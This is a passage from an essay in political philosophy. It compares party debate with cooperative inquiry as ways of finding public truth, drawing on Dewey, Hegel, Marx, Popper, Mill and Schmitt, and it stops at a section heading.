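# Public Debate and Cooperative Inquiry as Ways of Finding Public Truth

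## Dewey's objection to truth by party conflict

Public debate between parties and cooperative inquiry are two ways a society can try to find out what it needs to know before it acts. In party debate, organised sides argue in public, and each wants its own position to win. In cooperative inquiry, people investigate a question together, share their methods and results, and use tests to choose between their ideas. Modern democracies conduct much of their politics by party debate, in elections, parliaments and the press, while the natural sciences work largely by cooperative inquiry. People have long disagreed about whether party debate brings out the truth, and the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) objected to the view that it does.

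In a few pages of *Liberalism and Social Action*, Dewey (1935) objects to the idea that parties bring out the truths a public needs by fighting one another in public discussion. He calls it "a kind of political watered-down version of the Hegelian dialectic" and says the method has nothing in common with the cooperative inquiry behind the successes of physical science.

A public truth is a fact, or a judgement about the common interest, that a public needs in order to decide well, such as how many people are out of work or whether relief for them should come before help for business. Dialectic, for the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, is the process by which a view breaks down on its own terms and leads to another that explains and keeps what was right in it. In this passage, Dewey mentions only the last step, a synthesis that unites opposed ideas. He seems to object that believers in party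 conflict expect opposition alone to produce a truth that neither side brought to the argument.

Dewey studied under a Hegelian, George Sylvester Morris, and defended Hegelian idealism in his first books before giving it up at the University of Chicago, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Dewey*. In the same chapter of the 1935 book, he also argues against Marxists that only an "unusually credulous faith" in the dialectic of opposites could lead anyone to expect one class's use of force to turn into a classless democratic society.

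### The Depression and the decline of parliaments

Dewey wrote during the Great Depression. Output in the United States fell by 29% between 1929 and 1933, according to the St. Louis Fed's *How Bad Was the Great Depression?*. He was already a critic of both major American parties. Time reported that in October 1929, as chairman of a new league for independent political action, he accused them on the radio of surrendering to big business. In March 1931 he argued in The New Republic for a new party. He wrote that five to nine million unemployed people faced starvation or lived on charity, while Republicans and Democrats alike held that prosperity begins with large firms and descends to everyone else. He argued that both parties therefore made policy for producers and neglected what ordinary people could afford to buy.

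The 1931 article makes the later objection easier to understand. If both sides share an assumption, their debate will not expose it. A voter who followed every argument between the two parties would have learned a good deal about how each proposed to revive production, but little about consumption, because neither side had a reason to raise it. Dewey was himself arguing for a cause here, and his sweeping account of the old parties allows almost no exceptions in fifty years of American politics. The article also shows that he did not object to party action as such. In the 1935 book he even calls parties a practically necessary counterweight to a system that merely adds up individual votes.

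The collapse of democracies in Europe made the question more urgent. Twenty-six of twenty-eight European states were parliamentary democracies in 1920, and thirteen of these had become dictatorships by 1938, according to *Getting Mad or Going Mad?*, an essay on why these regimes broke down. Dewey connects the falling prestige of parliaments and the vote with the mistaken idea that intelligence is a private possession of individuals, which speakers reach by persuasion.

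History gives this diagnosis only weak support. Cornell, Møller and Skaaning (2017), in *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years*, counted 44 periods of democracy around the world between 1918 and 1939, 27 of which ended in breakdown before 1939. In Europe and the former British settler colonies, however, democracy did not break down in any country that had at least ten years of electoral democracy before the First World War. Britain, the United States and Denmark all practised party debate, and their democracies survived. A democracy's age, and the social conditions that went with it, distinguish the survivors from the failures far better than reliance on discussion does. Dewey partly concedes this when he says that none of the three great nations that had suppressed civil liberties had a long history of devotion to liberal ideals.

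Dewey might have welcomed one detail in the study. Three of Denmark's four main parties reached a large settlement on economic policy on 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor of Germany. Cornell and colleagues credit cooperation of this kind with keeping voters away from extremists.

### What Dewey grants to discussion and what he denies it

Dewey grants that government by discussion and conference is better than arbitrary rule. Discussion, he says, brings hidden "sore spots" to light, spreads new ideas, and encourages people to concern themselves with public affairs in a way that no despot does. It is also indispensable for working out an idea once someone has put it forward.

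Dewey's denial concerns an earlier stage, when plans are devised. He calls discussion and dialectic "weak reeds" to rely on for systematically originating comprehensive plans. Part of this objection depends on his politics. Dewey believed that piecemeal reform could not close the gap between what industry made possible and how people actually lived, and he wanted a socialised economy, which would require large-scale planning. Readers who expect good policy to come from many small corrections will consider the lack of comprehensive plans a lesser fault. It is harder to dismiss the weaker objection that people who only compare existing proposals may never think of the one they need.

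Dewey also objects that party politicians often use symbols as a substitute for contact with reality. He thinks language is probably the greatest human invention, but that a symbol is useful only when it keeps people in contact with the reality behind it. Politics by discussion works through words, and mass literacy, the telegraph, cheap postage and the printing press had greatly increased the number of people those words could influence. Dewey thought propaganda was the inevitable result of combining these means with a form of government that makes politicians depend on words to move the public.

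Dewey wants to restore honesty and impartiality to public discussion, which he complains people carry on mainly for party supremacy or to impose some concealed interest. But he says explicitly that the need goes further. Even if every speaker were sincere, he thinks, the public's use of intelligence would still be deficient as long as it identified intelligence with discussion and persuasion alone, because nobody would have the habit of investigating social policies as causes and tracing their effects.

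### The comparison with physics

Dewey turns to the history of physics to show what is missing. People once thought, he says, that they could discover the structure and laws of nature by discussion. They compared the ideas already current, and so purified and clarified them. Investigators later replaced this method with experimental observation, guided by comprehensive working hypotheses and supported by mathematics.

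Comparing opinions differs from experimenting in what can count against an idea. Two people who compare their opinions can find a contradiction in one of them or a compromise between them, but they are still working only with the opinions they started with. An experimenter works out what would happen if a hypothesis were true, then checks whether it does. The result may contradict everyone's opinion, and may also suggest a possibility that nobody had considered.

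Dewey adds that this kind of intelligence belongs to a community more than to a person. He cites the economist Henry George, who saw no sign that the builders of fast ocean ships were physically or mentally superior to ancestors whose best vessel was a coracle of wicker and hide. The later builders had better knowledge and techniques available to them. Dewey hopes for similar progress in politics. An ordinary mechanic is intelligent about engines because he can draw on generations of other people's work, and ordinary citizens could judge policy far better if their institutions gave them access to comparable knowledge.

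Dewey says the contrast between politics and the control of nature "is to be taken literally". His evidence is the growth of industry, and some of it is careless. He says that productivity had multiplied nine million times in a single generation, which no ordinary measure of output could support, and the book has no references. The main problem, though, is his inference. The success of physics is good evidence that experiment works better than comparing opinions on questions about physical nature, but it does not show that the same is true of banking or unemployment, where an investigator can rarely isolate a cause and the people under study can read the results. Dewey partly admits this at the end of the book, where he says that people can find out whether the experimental method works in social affairs "only by trying".

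### Dewey's call for better debate

Eight years earlier, in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey had put the emphasis differently. The book was partly a reply to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had argued that modern society is too complex for the ordinary citizen and that qualified experts should make the decisions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dewey's Political Philosophy*). Dewey answers in the last chapter, *The Problem of Method*, that the essential need is to improve "the methods and conditions of debate, discussion and persuasion", which he calls the problem of the public.

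Dewey thinks experts should inquire and make the facts known, but should not frame or execute policy. The public needs to be able to judge how the results bear on common concerns, but does not need the skill to carry out the investigations. He argues that experts who form a class apart lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. In his comparison, the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He sees a similar value in voting, because politicians who must win a vote have to consult and persuade people first.

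The chapter also qualifies the later comparison with physics, because Dewey warns against treating the human sciences like the physical ones. Better knowledge of human nature would change how people behave and so require new knowledge, whereas discovering what causes malaria does not change the cause. His experimental approach to politics is chiefly a habit of mind in which people treat a policy as a working hypothesis, watch its consequences with good instruments, and revise it readily. This proposal is more modest than the 1935 contrast taken literally, and easier to defend.

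Dewey still supported free discussion in 1935. In the same book he quotes at length, as "the creed of a fighting liberalism", an opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court, who held that people need free thought and speech to discover political truth. (Dewey calls the opinion a dissent, but it was a concurrence.) In *Creative Democracy*, Dewey (1939) described democracy as faith that people can conduct their disputes "as cooperative undertakings" in which both parties learn. Such cooperation, he says, may include rivalry, as in sport. He therefore accepts disagreement and even competition, but objects to relying on a contest in which each side tries to win and nobody has the task of finding the truth.

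### Four jobs and two kinds of claim

Dewey's judgement of discussion depends on what he expects it to do, so it helps to separate four jobs that any method may do well or badly. The first is to originate ideas by producing an explanation or a plan that nobody has yet proposed. The second is to disclose evidence by getting facts that some people know, or could find out, to those who have to decide. The third is to test claims by exposing them to a result that could show them false. The fourth is to settle a dispute in public, so that people can act on a decision and the losers have reason to accept it.

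Dewey credits discussion with disclosure, since it brings the sore spots to light. He also credits it with settlement, most clearly in 1927, when he notes that a defeated minority takes some satisfaction from having had its chance and may win next time. He thinks discussion is inferior to experiment for testing ideas, and the history of physics supports him. His case is weaker on origination, although that is the job he names in his complaint. An experiment needs a hypothesis to test, and in the passage on physics Dewey does not explain where the comprehensive ones come from. Elsewhere in the chapter he speaks of "bold imaginative ventures" of invention, and rivalry between people who want to prove each other wrong might well prompt some of these.

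The kind of claim in dispute also matters. Empirical claims are about what is or will be the case, while normative claims are about what is good or fair, or what people ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Dewey's view with some people who find a giant rock blocking their path to the beach. "Climbing over will take half an hour" would be an empirical claim, which they can test by climbing. "The beach is worth half an hour's climb" would be a normative claim. Learning how hard the climb is may lead them to reconsider how much they want to reach the beach, but they can't work out what the beach is worth from measurements of the rock alone.

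Suppose one of the walkers wants to go home and insists that nobody could climb the rock, whatever the others find when they try. That walker is an advocate, someone who argues for a fixed position regardless of the evidence. Suppose also that the group leaves the decision to a friend who stayed behind and has not seen the rock. The friend is the judge, who decides between the sides and has to rely on what the others choose to report. In party debate, the politicians are often advocates and the voters are the judge. Dewey's 1927 scheme keeps the public as judge, but the public hears from people whose job is to find the facts as well as from those who want to win.

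Most political claims are partly empirical and partly normative. Someone who says in 1931 that Congress should feed the unemployed is making empirical claims about how many people are hungry and what relief would do to the economy, and a normative claim about whose needs come first. Dewey thought that inquiry could improve people's judgement of values as well as of facts, but he did not expect it to make them all agree. Even when people form their opinions on good evidence, he wrote in 1927, they will still differ about which policy is best to try.

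## Hegel's dialectic and his view of public debate

Dewey charged that faith in party conflict dilutes Hegel's dialectic. Hegel (1770–1831) did not recommend party debate as a way to find the truth. He wrote at some length about political assemblies and public opinion, but the benefits he expected from them differ from the one Dewey denies.

### How a view fails by its own standard

Anyone who criticises a view needs a standard to judge it by, and the people who hold the view may reject that standard. Hegel takes up this problem in the introduction to *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). A philosopher who brought in a standard from outside would first have to justify it. This is a difficulty for the idea, which Hegel says seems natural, that we should examine our knowledge as an instrument before we use it. His answer is to judge each view by its own standard. Anyone who claims to know something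 also has some idea of what knowing it would require, and a critic can check the claim against that idea.

The first chapter of the book gives an example. Someone holds that the surest knowledge is of what is immediately present, before any general concepts are applied. Asked what is present, this person answers that it is night now. Hegel suggests writing the answer down, since a truth should stay true when written down. By noon the note is false. The word "now" still applies, but it applies to any moment, so it expresses something general. The view fails by its own standard because it relies on the generality it excluded. This specific failure leads to the next view Hegel examines, which allows general terms and takes the objects of knowledge to be things with general properties, such as salt, which is both white and cubical.

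Hegel calls this kind of failure determinate negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hegel's Dialectics* (2016), he complained that philosophers who simply discard premises that lead to a contradiction have nothing left and must wait for a new idea. He thought they overlook what they have learned, because the particular reason a view fails shows what a better view must include. He calls the step to that better view *aufheben*, a German verb that can mean both to cancel and to preserve. In the preface to *The Phenomenology of Mind*, he compares rival systems of philosophy to a bud, a blossom and a fruit. Each displaces the one before it, so one might say the blossom refutes the bud, but the plant needs all three.

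The same steps fit a political argument. Suppose a government charges every household the same sum in tax because it believes the state should burden everyone equally. The tax takes a day's earnings from one household and two months' earnings from another. It fails the government's own standard of equal burdens, and the failure shows that the government left out ability to pay. A tax in proportion to income keeps the original aim and corrects the omission. An opponent who complained that the original tax would lose votes might also be right, but nobody would learn anything about equal burdens from that complaint.

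### Where the three-word formula comes from

Many people know Hegel's dialectic as "thesis, antithesis, synthesis". Immanuel Kant used "thesis" and "antithesis" for pairs of opposed claims that reason seems able to prove equally well, and J. G. Fichte put the three words together in the 1790s. In *The Hegel Legend of "Thesis-Antithesis-Synthesis"*, Gustav Mueller (1958) traced their use as a summary of Hegel to Heinrich Moritz Chalybäus's popular lectures on recent German philosophy, published in 1837. Mueller found only one place where Hegel uses the three words together, in a criticism of Kant.

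Hegel liked to arrange things in threes. In *Part One of the Encyclopedia of Philosophical Sciences* he says that logic has three sides. A concept first seems fixed, then turns into its opposite because it is one-sided in some way, and finally the thinker grasps what the two have in common. The standard example, from the start of his logic, is the thought of pure being. Without further description, this thought has no content, so it can't be distinguished from the thought of nothing. Thinking of each as passing into the other gives the concept of becoming, which does have some content. Hegel adds that the three sides are moments of every concept rather than three separate parts.

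The formula fits this illustration but describes much of the rest badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports complaints even from interpreters who accept it. W. T. Stace noticed that some supposed triads have four terms and that one section of the logic has only two. J. N. Findlay objected that the third term is sometimes only one of several that could have reconciled the other two. Some scholars now prefer to say that each concept itself goes through all three moments, so that a step in the argument involves only the concept that fails and the one that replaces it. Hegel's own attitude is less hostile than Mueller made it sound. In the preface of 1807 he credits the threefold form with scientific importance, then attacks people who reduce it to "a lifeless schema" and stick it on everything, like labels on the boxes in a grocer's stall.

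The formula matters for politics because it suggests that two opposing views exist from the start and that the truth will be a blend of them. In Hegel's examples, however, the opposition usually arises from a defect in the first view, and that defect determines what follows. A note in the *Encyclopedia* also distinguishes dialectic from "live and let live" fairness, which gives each side its turn.

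### The party that wins by splitting

Hegel discusses an actual quarrel between parties in a passage of *The Phenomenology of Mind* on the Enlightenment. Enlightenment thinkers had attacked religious faith as superstition. Once they had won, he writes, they disagreed about ultimate reality. One camp held that it is an absolute being beyond anything people can experience, and the other that it is matter.

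Hegel argues that the two camps reach the same abstraction from different starting points. Those who believe in an absolute being start from thought and refuse to describe this being in finite terms, so they are left with something that simply is, outside the human mind. The materialists start from the senses, but Hegel points out that nobody sees or tastes matter itself, only a colour, a stone or some salt. To arrive at matter itself, the materialists have to think away the colour and the taste, and they too are left with something that simply is. Each camp finds the other's view horrible or foolish because each stops thinking too early.

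Both camps failed because they tried to describe reality apart from any relation to the people who think about it, which left them unable to say anything about it. Hegel next considers a view in which people of the Enlightenment understand the world in terms of what is useful. A useful thing exists in its own right but also for somebody. The chapter that follows is about the terror of the French Revolution, so Hegel does not present this view as a happy ending.

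Hegel's argument works against people who say that their ultimate reality has no properties, but most participants in the quarrel gave it some. Baron d'Holbach, a leading materialist of the period, held that matter moves and acts by fixed laws, while many believers in a non-Christian God thought he had designed the world wisely, so they disagreed about more than a word. Hegel makes the two positions coincide partly by describing both very abstractly, which is a temptation for any critic who wants to show that two parties hold the same view.

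Hegel introduces the quarrel among the enlighteners with the general claim that a party proves it has won when it "breaks up into two parties", even though the split looks like a misfortune. A party begins one-sided, because it stands for one principle against another. If it wins and then divides over the same question it had fought its opponent about, the opponent's principle has supporters inside it. The enlighteners had fought against faith in a being beyond the world, and one of their own camps came to believe in such a being. They could then have the argument among themselves, and in a clearer form.

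Suppose that in 1931 the supporters of federal relief for the unemployed defeat opponents who say relief destroys the will to work. The winners then divide over whether to give the unemployed cash or jobs on public works. Those who favour public works have adopted the defeated side's worry about idleness, but nobody in the new argument proposes to give the unemployed nothing.

Hegel's claim is an unreliable test of victory. Parties also split because they have lost, or because two people want to lead them, and an observer can only tell which has happened by looking at what the factions disagree about. A party that has absorbed an objection may still be wrong. Hegel also describes something people recognise in hindsight, and he gives party members no method for bringing it about. His account nevertheless differs a good deal from the belief that Dewey attacks. In Hegel's account, one of the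 two original parties loses instead of meeting the other in the middle, and any progress comes from disagreement among the winners about their own position.

### What Hegel expects of an assembly

Hegel's *Philosophy of Right*, published when Prussia had no national parliament, describes the assembly of a rational state, which he calls the Estates. Landowners sit in one house by right of birth. The other house consists of deputies from trade bodies, local communities and other associations, so that fields such as commerce and manufacturing have members who know them firsthand. Hegel opposed a general popular vote. He argued that in a large state one vote counts for so little that many people do not bother to cast it, and a small caucus then controls the result.

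Hegel thinks senior civil servants have more insight into the state's needs and more practice than deputies, and could do what is best without an assembly. But deputies can see what minor officials do when their superiors are not looking, and they know about urgent needs in their own line of work. He adds that officials who expect public criticism will prepare their plans more carefully and from better motives. For example, a minister who expects a hostile deputy to ask what a canal costs has a reason to check the cost beforehand, and the check is useful even if the deputy never asks. Dewey made a related point in 1927 about politicians who have to win votes.

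Hegel wants deputies to be free of binding instructions from the people who choose them, because they should deliberate together and "reciprocally instruct and convince each other". A deputy under orders would be an advocate, and could instruct the others but not be open to conviction. Hegel also wants the debates to be public. People usually suppose, he says, that everyone knows in advance what is best for the state and that the assembly merely talks it over. He thinks the reverse is true, and that citizens learn from the debates what their interests really are. Ministers find it irksome to need wit and eloquence against their critics. But a great assembly, where "one shrewd idea devours another", is a harder test for a proposal than a man's fireside, where his wife and friends are listening. (The remark comes from the additions to the book, which Hegel's editor Eduard Gans put together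 from students' lecture notes.)

Hegel defends argument without permanent sides. He calls it a misfortune if the executive and the Estates behave like two parties, each trying to wrest something from the other. He praises the English rule that ministers must sit in parliament because it links the executive to the legislature, but he says little about the organised opposition those ministers faced there.

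Hegel derives these claims mainly from his theory of the state and supports them with occasional references to England and France. His point about officials is the most plausible, since it assumes only that they dislike public embarrassment. His claim that deputies will convince one another is much less certain. Hegel wants deputies to put the general interest first, but he also has them chosen by particular trades, and a manufacturer's deputy may have strong reasons to remain unconvinced about a tariff.

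### Public opinion and its lack of a criterion

Hegel thinks less well of opinion outside the assembly. He says it contains the true principles of justice and the real needs of the country, in the form of common sense, but mixed with ignorance and bad judgement, so it deserves both respect and contempt. Public opinion has "no criterion of discrimination", meaning that the public cannot separate the true from the false in its own opinions. How passionately people hold an opinion does not show whether it is true.

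According to Hegel, the sciences do not belong to the field of opinion, because a scientist states a definite meaning openly, whereas a writer of opinion can work by hints and clever phrases. Hegel says that independence from public opinion is the first condition of achieving anything great, in life or in science, and that the public will later accept the achievement and turn it into one of its prejudices. Dewey also contrasts science with the exchange of opinions, but he wants citizens to acquire some of the scientist's habits, while Hegel is content for the public to accept the results later. Hegel also counts philosophy as a science, so he does not distinguish science from opinion by its use of experiment.

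Because the public cannot do this sorting itself, Hegel leaves it to experienced officials and to the "great man" who can tell his age what its will is. But officials can all make the same mistake, and the public cannot tell a great man from a crank until one of them has succeeded. This low view of the public is also in some tension with the claim that public criticism keeps officials careful, because critics who cannot recognise a good plan might punish officials for it as readily as for a bad one. Hegel could reply that the criticism that counts comes from deputies, who he thinks should already have held managerial or official posts.

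Recent interpreters disagree about how deep the public's errors go. Ng (2021), in *Public Opinion and Ideology in Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, argues that Hegel treats public opinion as ideology, a set of false beliefs that helps to keep unjust arrangements in place. On this reading, people judge public affairs from their position in society, as members of a class or an occupation, and form their opinions by arguing in public. They deceive themselves without anyone else needing to lie to them. Ng contrasts belief in American exceptionalism with a town's belief, based on a false government assurance, that its water is safe to drink. Better information will correct the belief about the water. Information alone is much less likely to change a belief in American exceptionalism, because people who gave it up would have to change their idea of what it means to be American.

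Ng answers Andreja Novakovic, who argued in 2017 that Hegel has no concept of ideology. Novakovic relies on Hegel's remark that nobody can deceive a people about its essential character, and says that the confusions Hegel describes do not justify unjust relationships. The text supports Ng on self-deception, since Hegel writes that a people deceives itself about how it knows its own character. The evidence that this deception protects injustice is weaker. Hegel says that the world of work and trade produces extreme poverty alongside great wealth, and elsewhere that opinion is full of error, but the conclusion that these errors help to excuse the poverty is Ng's.

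Russell (2024), in *You Can't Spell Opinion without I*, argues that for Hegel falsehood is a necessary part of public opinion, not just something misinformation brings in from outside. This follows closely from what Hegel says about the mixture of truth and error. Russell also claims that all opinions are false, even correct ones, because an opinion is really about the person who holds it. That doesn't help people decide whether a bridge is safe, since an engineer's correct opinion and a crank's incorrect one would both count as false. Russell also cites a letter of 1808 in which Hegel worries that freedom of the press could degenerate into a frenzy of factions devouring each other, so Hegel evidently preferred conflict between ideas in an assembly to conflict between factions in the newspapers.

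If Ng is right about how opinions form, more debate among the same groups will not remove their shared errors, because the groups acquire those errors in debate. This would strengthen Dewey's claim that making every speaker sincere would not be enough.

### Marx on opposites that nobody can reconcile

Karl Marx went through Hegel's theory of the state paragraph by paragraph in an 1843 manuscript that was not published until 1927. He objects to Hegel's idea that the Estates mediate between the government and the people. The north and south poles are opposites, Marx says, but both are poles and share one nature. A pole and something that is not a pole have nothing in common, and no third thing can bring them together. He thinks Hegel mistakes this second kind of opposition, a real conflict, for the first. In Hegel's scheme, the crown, the executive and the Estates also take turns as the mediator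 and as one of the extremes. Marx compares this to a doctor who tries to make peace between a husband and wife, until the wife has to step in between the doctor and her husband.

Hegel admits that the crown and the classes of society start out as extremes, and that fixed hostility between them is as likely as harmony. If the Estates ever opposed the executive in substance, he says, the state would be in the throes of destruction. He therefore accepts that some oppositions cannot be reconciled, but he believes that a healthy state contains none of them, because the Estates deal only with specialised and rather trifling matters. Yet the Estates also vote on taxes and help to make the laws, and the conflict he describes in his remarks about poverty is not trifling. Marx is right that a constitution cannot guarantee agreement by giving somebody the role of mediator.

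His objection is weaker against dialectic as a method of criticism. A landowner who defends a grain tariff by saying that it benefits everyone has accepted a standard, and a hungry labourer can hold the landowner to it even if their interests are opposed. The labourer may win the argument and still have to pay the tariff. Marx criticises Hegel in much the same way, by judging the Estates against Hegel's own claim that they unite the people with the state.

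### Popper on tolerating contradictions

In *What Is Dialectic?* (1940), the philosopher Karl Popper agrees that contradictions have helped people make intellectual progress, but he argues that they help only because people refuse to tolerate them. A physicist who finds that a theory contradicts an observation tries to change the theory or checks the observation. Someone who accepted contradictions would have no reason to do either, and could answer any critic by saying that contradictions are fruitful.

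Popper also points out that in ordinary logic a person who accepts one contradiction must accept every statement. Suppose someone accepts both *p*, "relief harms industry", and *not-p*, "relief does not harm industry". If *p* is true, then *p or q* is also true, where *q* can be any statement, such as "the moon is a cheese". But *not-p* rules out *p*, so *q* must be true. The same steps would prove that the moon is not a cheese, so the person can no longer use argument to tell truth from falsehood.

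The simplest defence of Hegel is that he does not tolerate contradictions either. In his account, a contradiction makes a view collapse, and the next view has to overcome it. Unlike in an ordinary refutation, he thinks the collapse teaches something definite, but he can think this without continuing to believe both claims. This defence may not cover everything he wrote, because he also thought that reason necessarily generates contradictions. The logician Graham Priest reads him as holding that some contradictions are true. To block the proof that a contradiction implies every claim, Priest uses a logic that does not allow its last step, from *p or q* and *not-p* to *q*.

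Hegel claims that each failure makes the next view necessary. Popper's simpler and more damaging objection is that a contradiction shows people that something is wrong, but somebody still has to think of a better theory, and may not manage it. In the flat tax example, a proportional income tax would meet the objection, but so might a property tax or an income tax whose rate rises with earnings. Knowing why a proposal failed narrows the search for a better one but doesn't finish it. Findlay noticed a similar problem in Hegel's logic, where other third terms would sometimes have worked as well.

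Popper accepts that the formula "thesis, antithesis, synthesis" describes some episodes in the history of science quite well. Physicists replaced the particle theory of light with a wave theory, and later adopted a theory that preserves something of both. But they did so because of experimental results that the wave theory could not explain, and they could not have obtained those results by comparing the two older theories.

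### Whether "watered-down" is fair

Dewey's word fairly describes the belief he was attacking. People who trust party conflict to produce the truth have kept the opposition in Hegel's dialectic but dropped the self-criticism. A party usually judges its rival by its own standards, or by whatever will move voters. When it refutes the rival's policy, it doesn't have to work out what a better policy would need, and it generally recommends the one it already had. Hegel himself says in the preface to *The Phenomenology of Mind* that giving reasons for a proposition and then refuting its opposite, which is very nearly what happens in a formal debate, "is not the form in which truth can appear".

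Hegel's procedure requires people to abandon a view that fails by its own standard, so an advocate cannot carry it out. A listener who hears two advocates expose the inconsistencies in each other's cases might still do it, if willing to look for a position that neither proposed. Researchers have since built procedures for group decisions on roughly this idea.

Even at full strength, dialectic could not replace the inquiry Dewey wanted, because a view can fully meet its own standard and still be false. For example, two parties may each have a consistent account of how many people are out of work, and somebody will have to count the unemployed to find out which is right. Dialectic is better suited to finding a conflict between an aim and the policy meant to serve it, as with the flat tax, and it can help people revise a normative claim they had not thought through.

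Hegel valued assemblies because deputies report things that ministers would otherwise miss, officials take more care when they expect critics, and citizens learn by listening. This case for public debate does not depend on dialectic, because any of these benefits could come from a debate that ended without a synthesis and with both sides still convinced that they were right.

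## The case for open debate before the public

Hegel left it to experienced officials to separate the true from the false in public opinion, but the English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought nobody was fit to do this. His most striking example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. Mill considered him the most enlightened man of his time, yet he authorised the persecution of Christians because he believed their religion would break society apart. Mill concludes that nobody should punish an opinion unless they are wiser than Marcus Aurelius.

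The example comes from the second chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), probably the best-known defence of open debate. The chapter also contains a careful version of the belief Dewey attacked, that truth can come out of a fight between parties.

### Three kinds of silenced opinion

Mill asks what the public loses when somebody silences an opinion that is true, one that is false, and one that is partly true.

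If a suppressed opinion is true, the public loses the chance to correct a mistake. Mill considers the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on judgements that may be wrong, so they should be able to ban harmful opinions on the same basis. He answers that there is a great difference between treating an opinion as true because critics have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed, and treating it as true in order to stop them from trying. A government that levies a tax leaves its critics free to show that the tax is a mistake. If it also bans criticism of the tax, it loses its best reason for thinking the tax is right.

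Mill thinks people correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience", not by discussion alone. They need discussion because few facts are clear without interpretation. Suppose unemployment rises after employers cut wages. One party says the cuts were too small, and the other says they caused the rise by leaving workers with less to spend. The unemployment figure fits both accounts, so people have to argue about what else would be true if each were right. Dewey could have agreed, but he would have added that somebody must then check whether those things are true. Mill says little in the chapter about how to obtain new experience.

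Mill calls the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood", and says that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down each time. He thinks the real advantage of a true opinion is that people tend to rediscover it until it reappears at a favourable moment. That may take centuries, so it does little to help a public that must decide about unemployment relief before the winter.

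Mill thinks that silencing a false opinion harms the people who hold the true one, because without opponents they forget the reasons for their belief and eventually much of what it means. He points out that Cicero studied his adversary's case at least as hard as his own. In Mill's view, people need to hear objections from those who believe them and argue for them as well as they can, not just from their own teachers, who will supply the refutations as well. A neutral expert could not easily replace such advocates, because a fair-minded summary may leave out whatever makes the view attractive.

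Mill exempts mathematics, where he says all the argument is on one side. He also expects people to agree on more questions as they learn more, and he would like teachers to find a substitute for the missing opponents. So the benefit he describes comes from facing serious objections, and members of a cooperative inquiry could get some of it by asking a colleague to attack their conclusions.

Mill thinks that when opinions conflict, most often each side has part of the truth. Educated people in the eighteenth century admired modern civilisation without reservation until Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacked it. Mill believes Rousseau was further from the truth than the people he attacked, but right about several things they had overlooked, such as the worth of a simple life and the hypocrisy of polite society. Similarly, a party of order and a party of progress are each useful because of what the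 other lacks. Very few people are impartial enough to combine such opposites themselves, so the public has to rely on "the rough process of a struggle between combatants fighting under hostile banners".

Two parties that share a blind spot, as Dewey thought the Republicans and Democrats did in 1931, will not find the truth they both miss by debating each other. Mill partly answers this problem. He does not limit the debate to the two largest parties, and he says that if any opinion deserves special encouragement, it is the minority opinion, because it represents neglected interests. But he leaves it to chance whether anyone expresses that opinion.

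### The bystander

Near the end of the chapter, Mill concedes that free discussion does not cure people of sectarianism and often makes it worse, since partisans reject a truth all the more violently when an opponent proclaims it. He says the clash of opinions instead benefits "the calmer and more disinterested bystander".

Mill's defence of debate works even if every speaker is a stubborn advocate, as long as somebody else is listening with an open mind. Hegel, by contrast, wanted deputies to convince each other, and Dewey in 1939 wanted both parties to a dispute to learn from it. Because Mill doesn't require the debaters to learn anything, his argument is much more realistic as a defence of party debate.

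It also makes everything depend on the bystander, and Mill has a low opinion of most people's judgement. On any matter that is not self-evident, he writes, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging. He does think the task becomes easier when both sides have an advocate, because hardly anyone can judge fairly after hearing only one. Yet he admits that debaters constantly use bad arguments, suppress facts and misrepresent their opponents. They often do so in good faith, so the law can't do much about it. (Whether a judge can still learn the facts from advocates who hide whatever hurts them is a question that economists have studied with mathematical models.)

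### Guizot's parliament and Schmitt's complaint

François Guizot, a historian and leading minister under King Louis-Philippe of France, gave parliament a more ambitious role. The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1923), in *The Crisis of Parliamentary Democracy*, treats him as the typical believer in government by discussion. According to Schmitt, Guizot held that reason is scattered in particles among the population and that parliament gathers them up. Those who hold power must always discuss, and so seek the truth together. They do this in public, which puts them under the citizens' control, and a free press encourages citizens to look for the truth themselves and tell it to those in power.

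Another German jurist, Robert von Mohl, had asked how anyone could be certain that the people with the particles of reason were the ones in parliament. Schmitt thinks liberals can only answer by trusting in competition. They expect a free clash of opinions to produce truth, just as they expect free trade to produce wealth. He objects that they give up any definite result, because the truth becomes whatever an endless competition yields. This objection is unfair to Mill, who says an opinion can survive every challenge and still be far from certain.

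Schmitt's more famous charge is that real discussion had disappeared from parliament. He defines discussion narrowly, as an exchange in which people try to persuade each other that something is true or just and are willing to be persuaded themselves. They must share some convictions and be free of party ties and selfish interests. Two rival businessmen who meet to divide up a market are negotiating, and nobody would expect them to do it in public. Schmitt argues that modern parties are much more like the businessmen. They calculate their interests and their chances of power, and a few leaders strike bargains in small, closed committees. The parties win over voters with propaganda that appeals to immediate interests and passions. He compares the surviving rules about open sessions to red flames painted on a radiator to suggest a fire.

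Richard Thoma, a fellow jurist, replied to Schmitt in a 1925 review. He agreed that hardly anyone still believed Guizot, but pointed out that an institution can change its purpose and outlive the theory first used to justify it. The German reformers of 1917, for example, had defended parliament on quite different grounds; according to Schmitt, they valued it mainly as a way to select able leaders. Thoma also denied that discussion had ended, arguing that it had moved into committees, party meetings and talks with experts and economic interests. Speeches in open session no longer persuaded the deputies, but journalists and other politicians read them, so they still helped to educate opinion outside parliament.

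In the preface to his second edition, Schmitt answered that usefulness is not a principle, and that people who defend parliament only as useful will have no defence left once something else works better. This is true, but many people would think that having a better alternative is a good reason to replace an institution. Schmitt also treats parliament's failings as well known, and does not try to measure how often debate changed a vote in his own day or in Guizot's. Thoma suspected him of wanting a nationalist dictator allied with the Catholic Church. Schmitt dismissed this as fantasy, though he supported the Nazi regime after 1933.

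The charge about party bargains damages Guizot's argument and Hegel's hope that deputies will convince each other. It does much less damage to Mill's argument. If party leaders settle a tariff in private and then defend it in public against an opposition that wants to replace them, voters can still hear both cases and choose. Schmitt's remark about propaganda is a more serious objection to Mill because it concerns the voters who hear the debate.

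### What an audience needs in order to pick the true side

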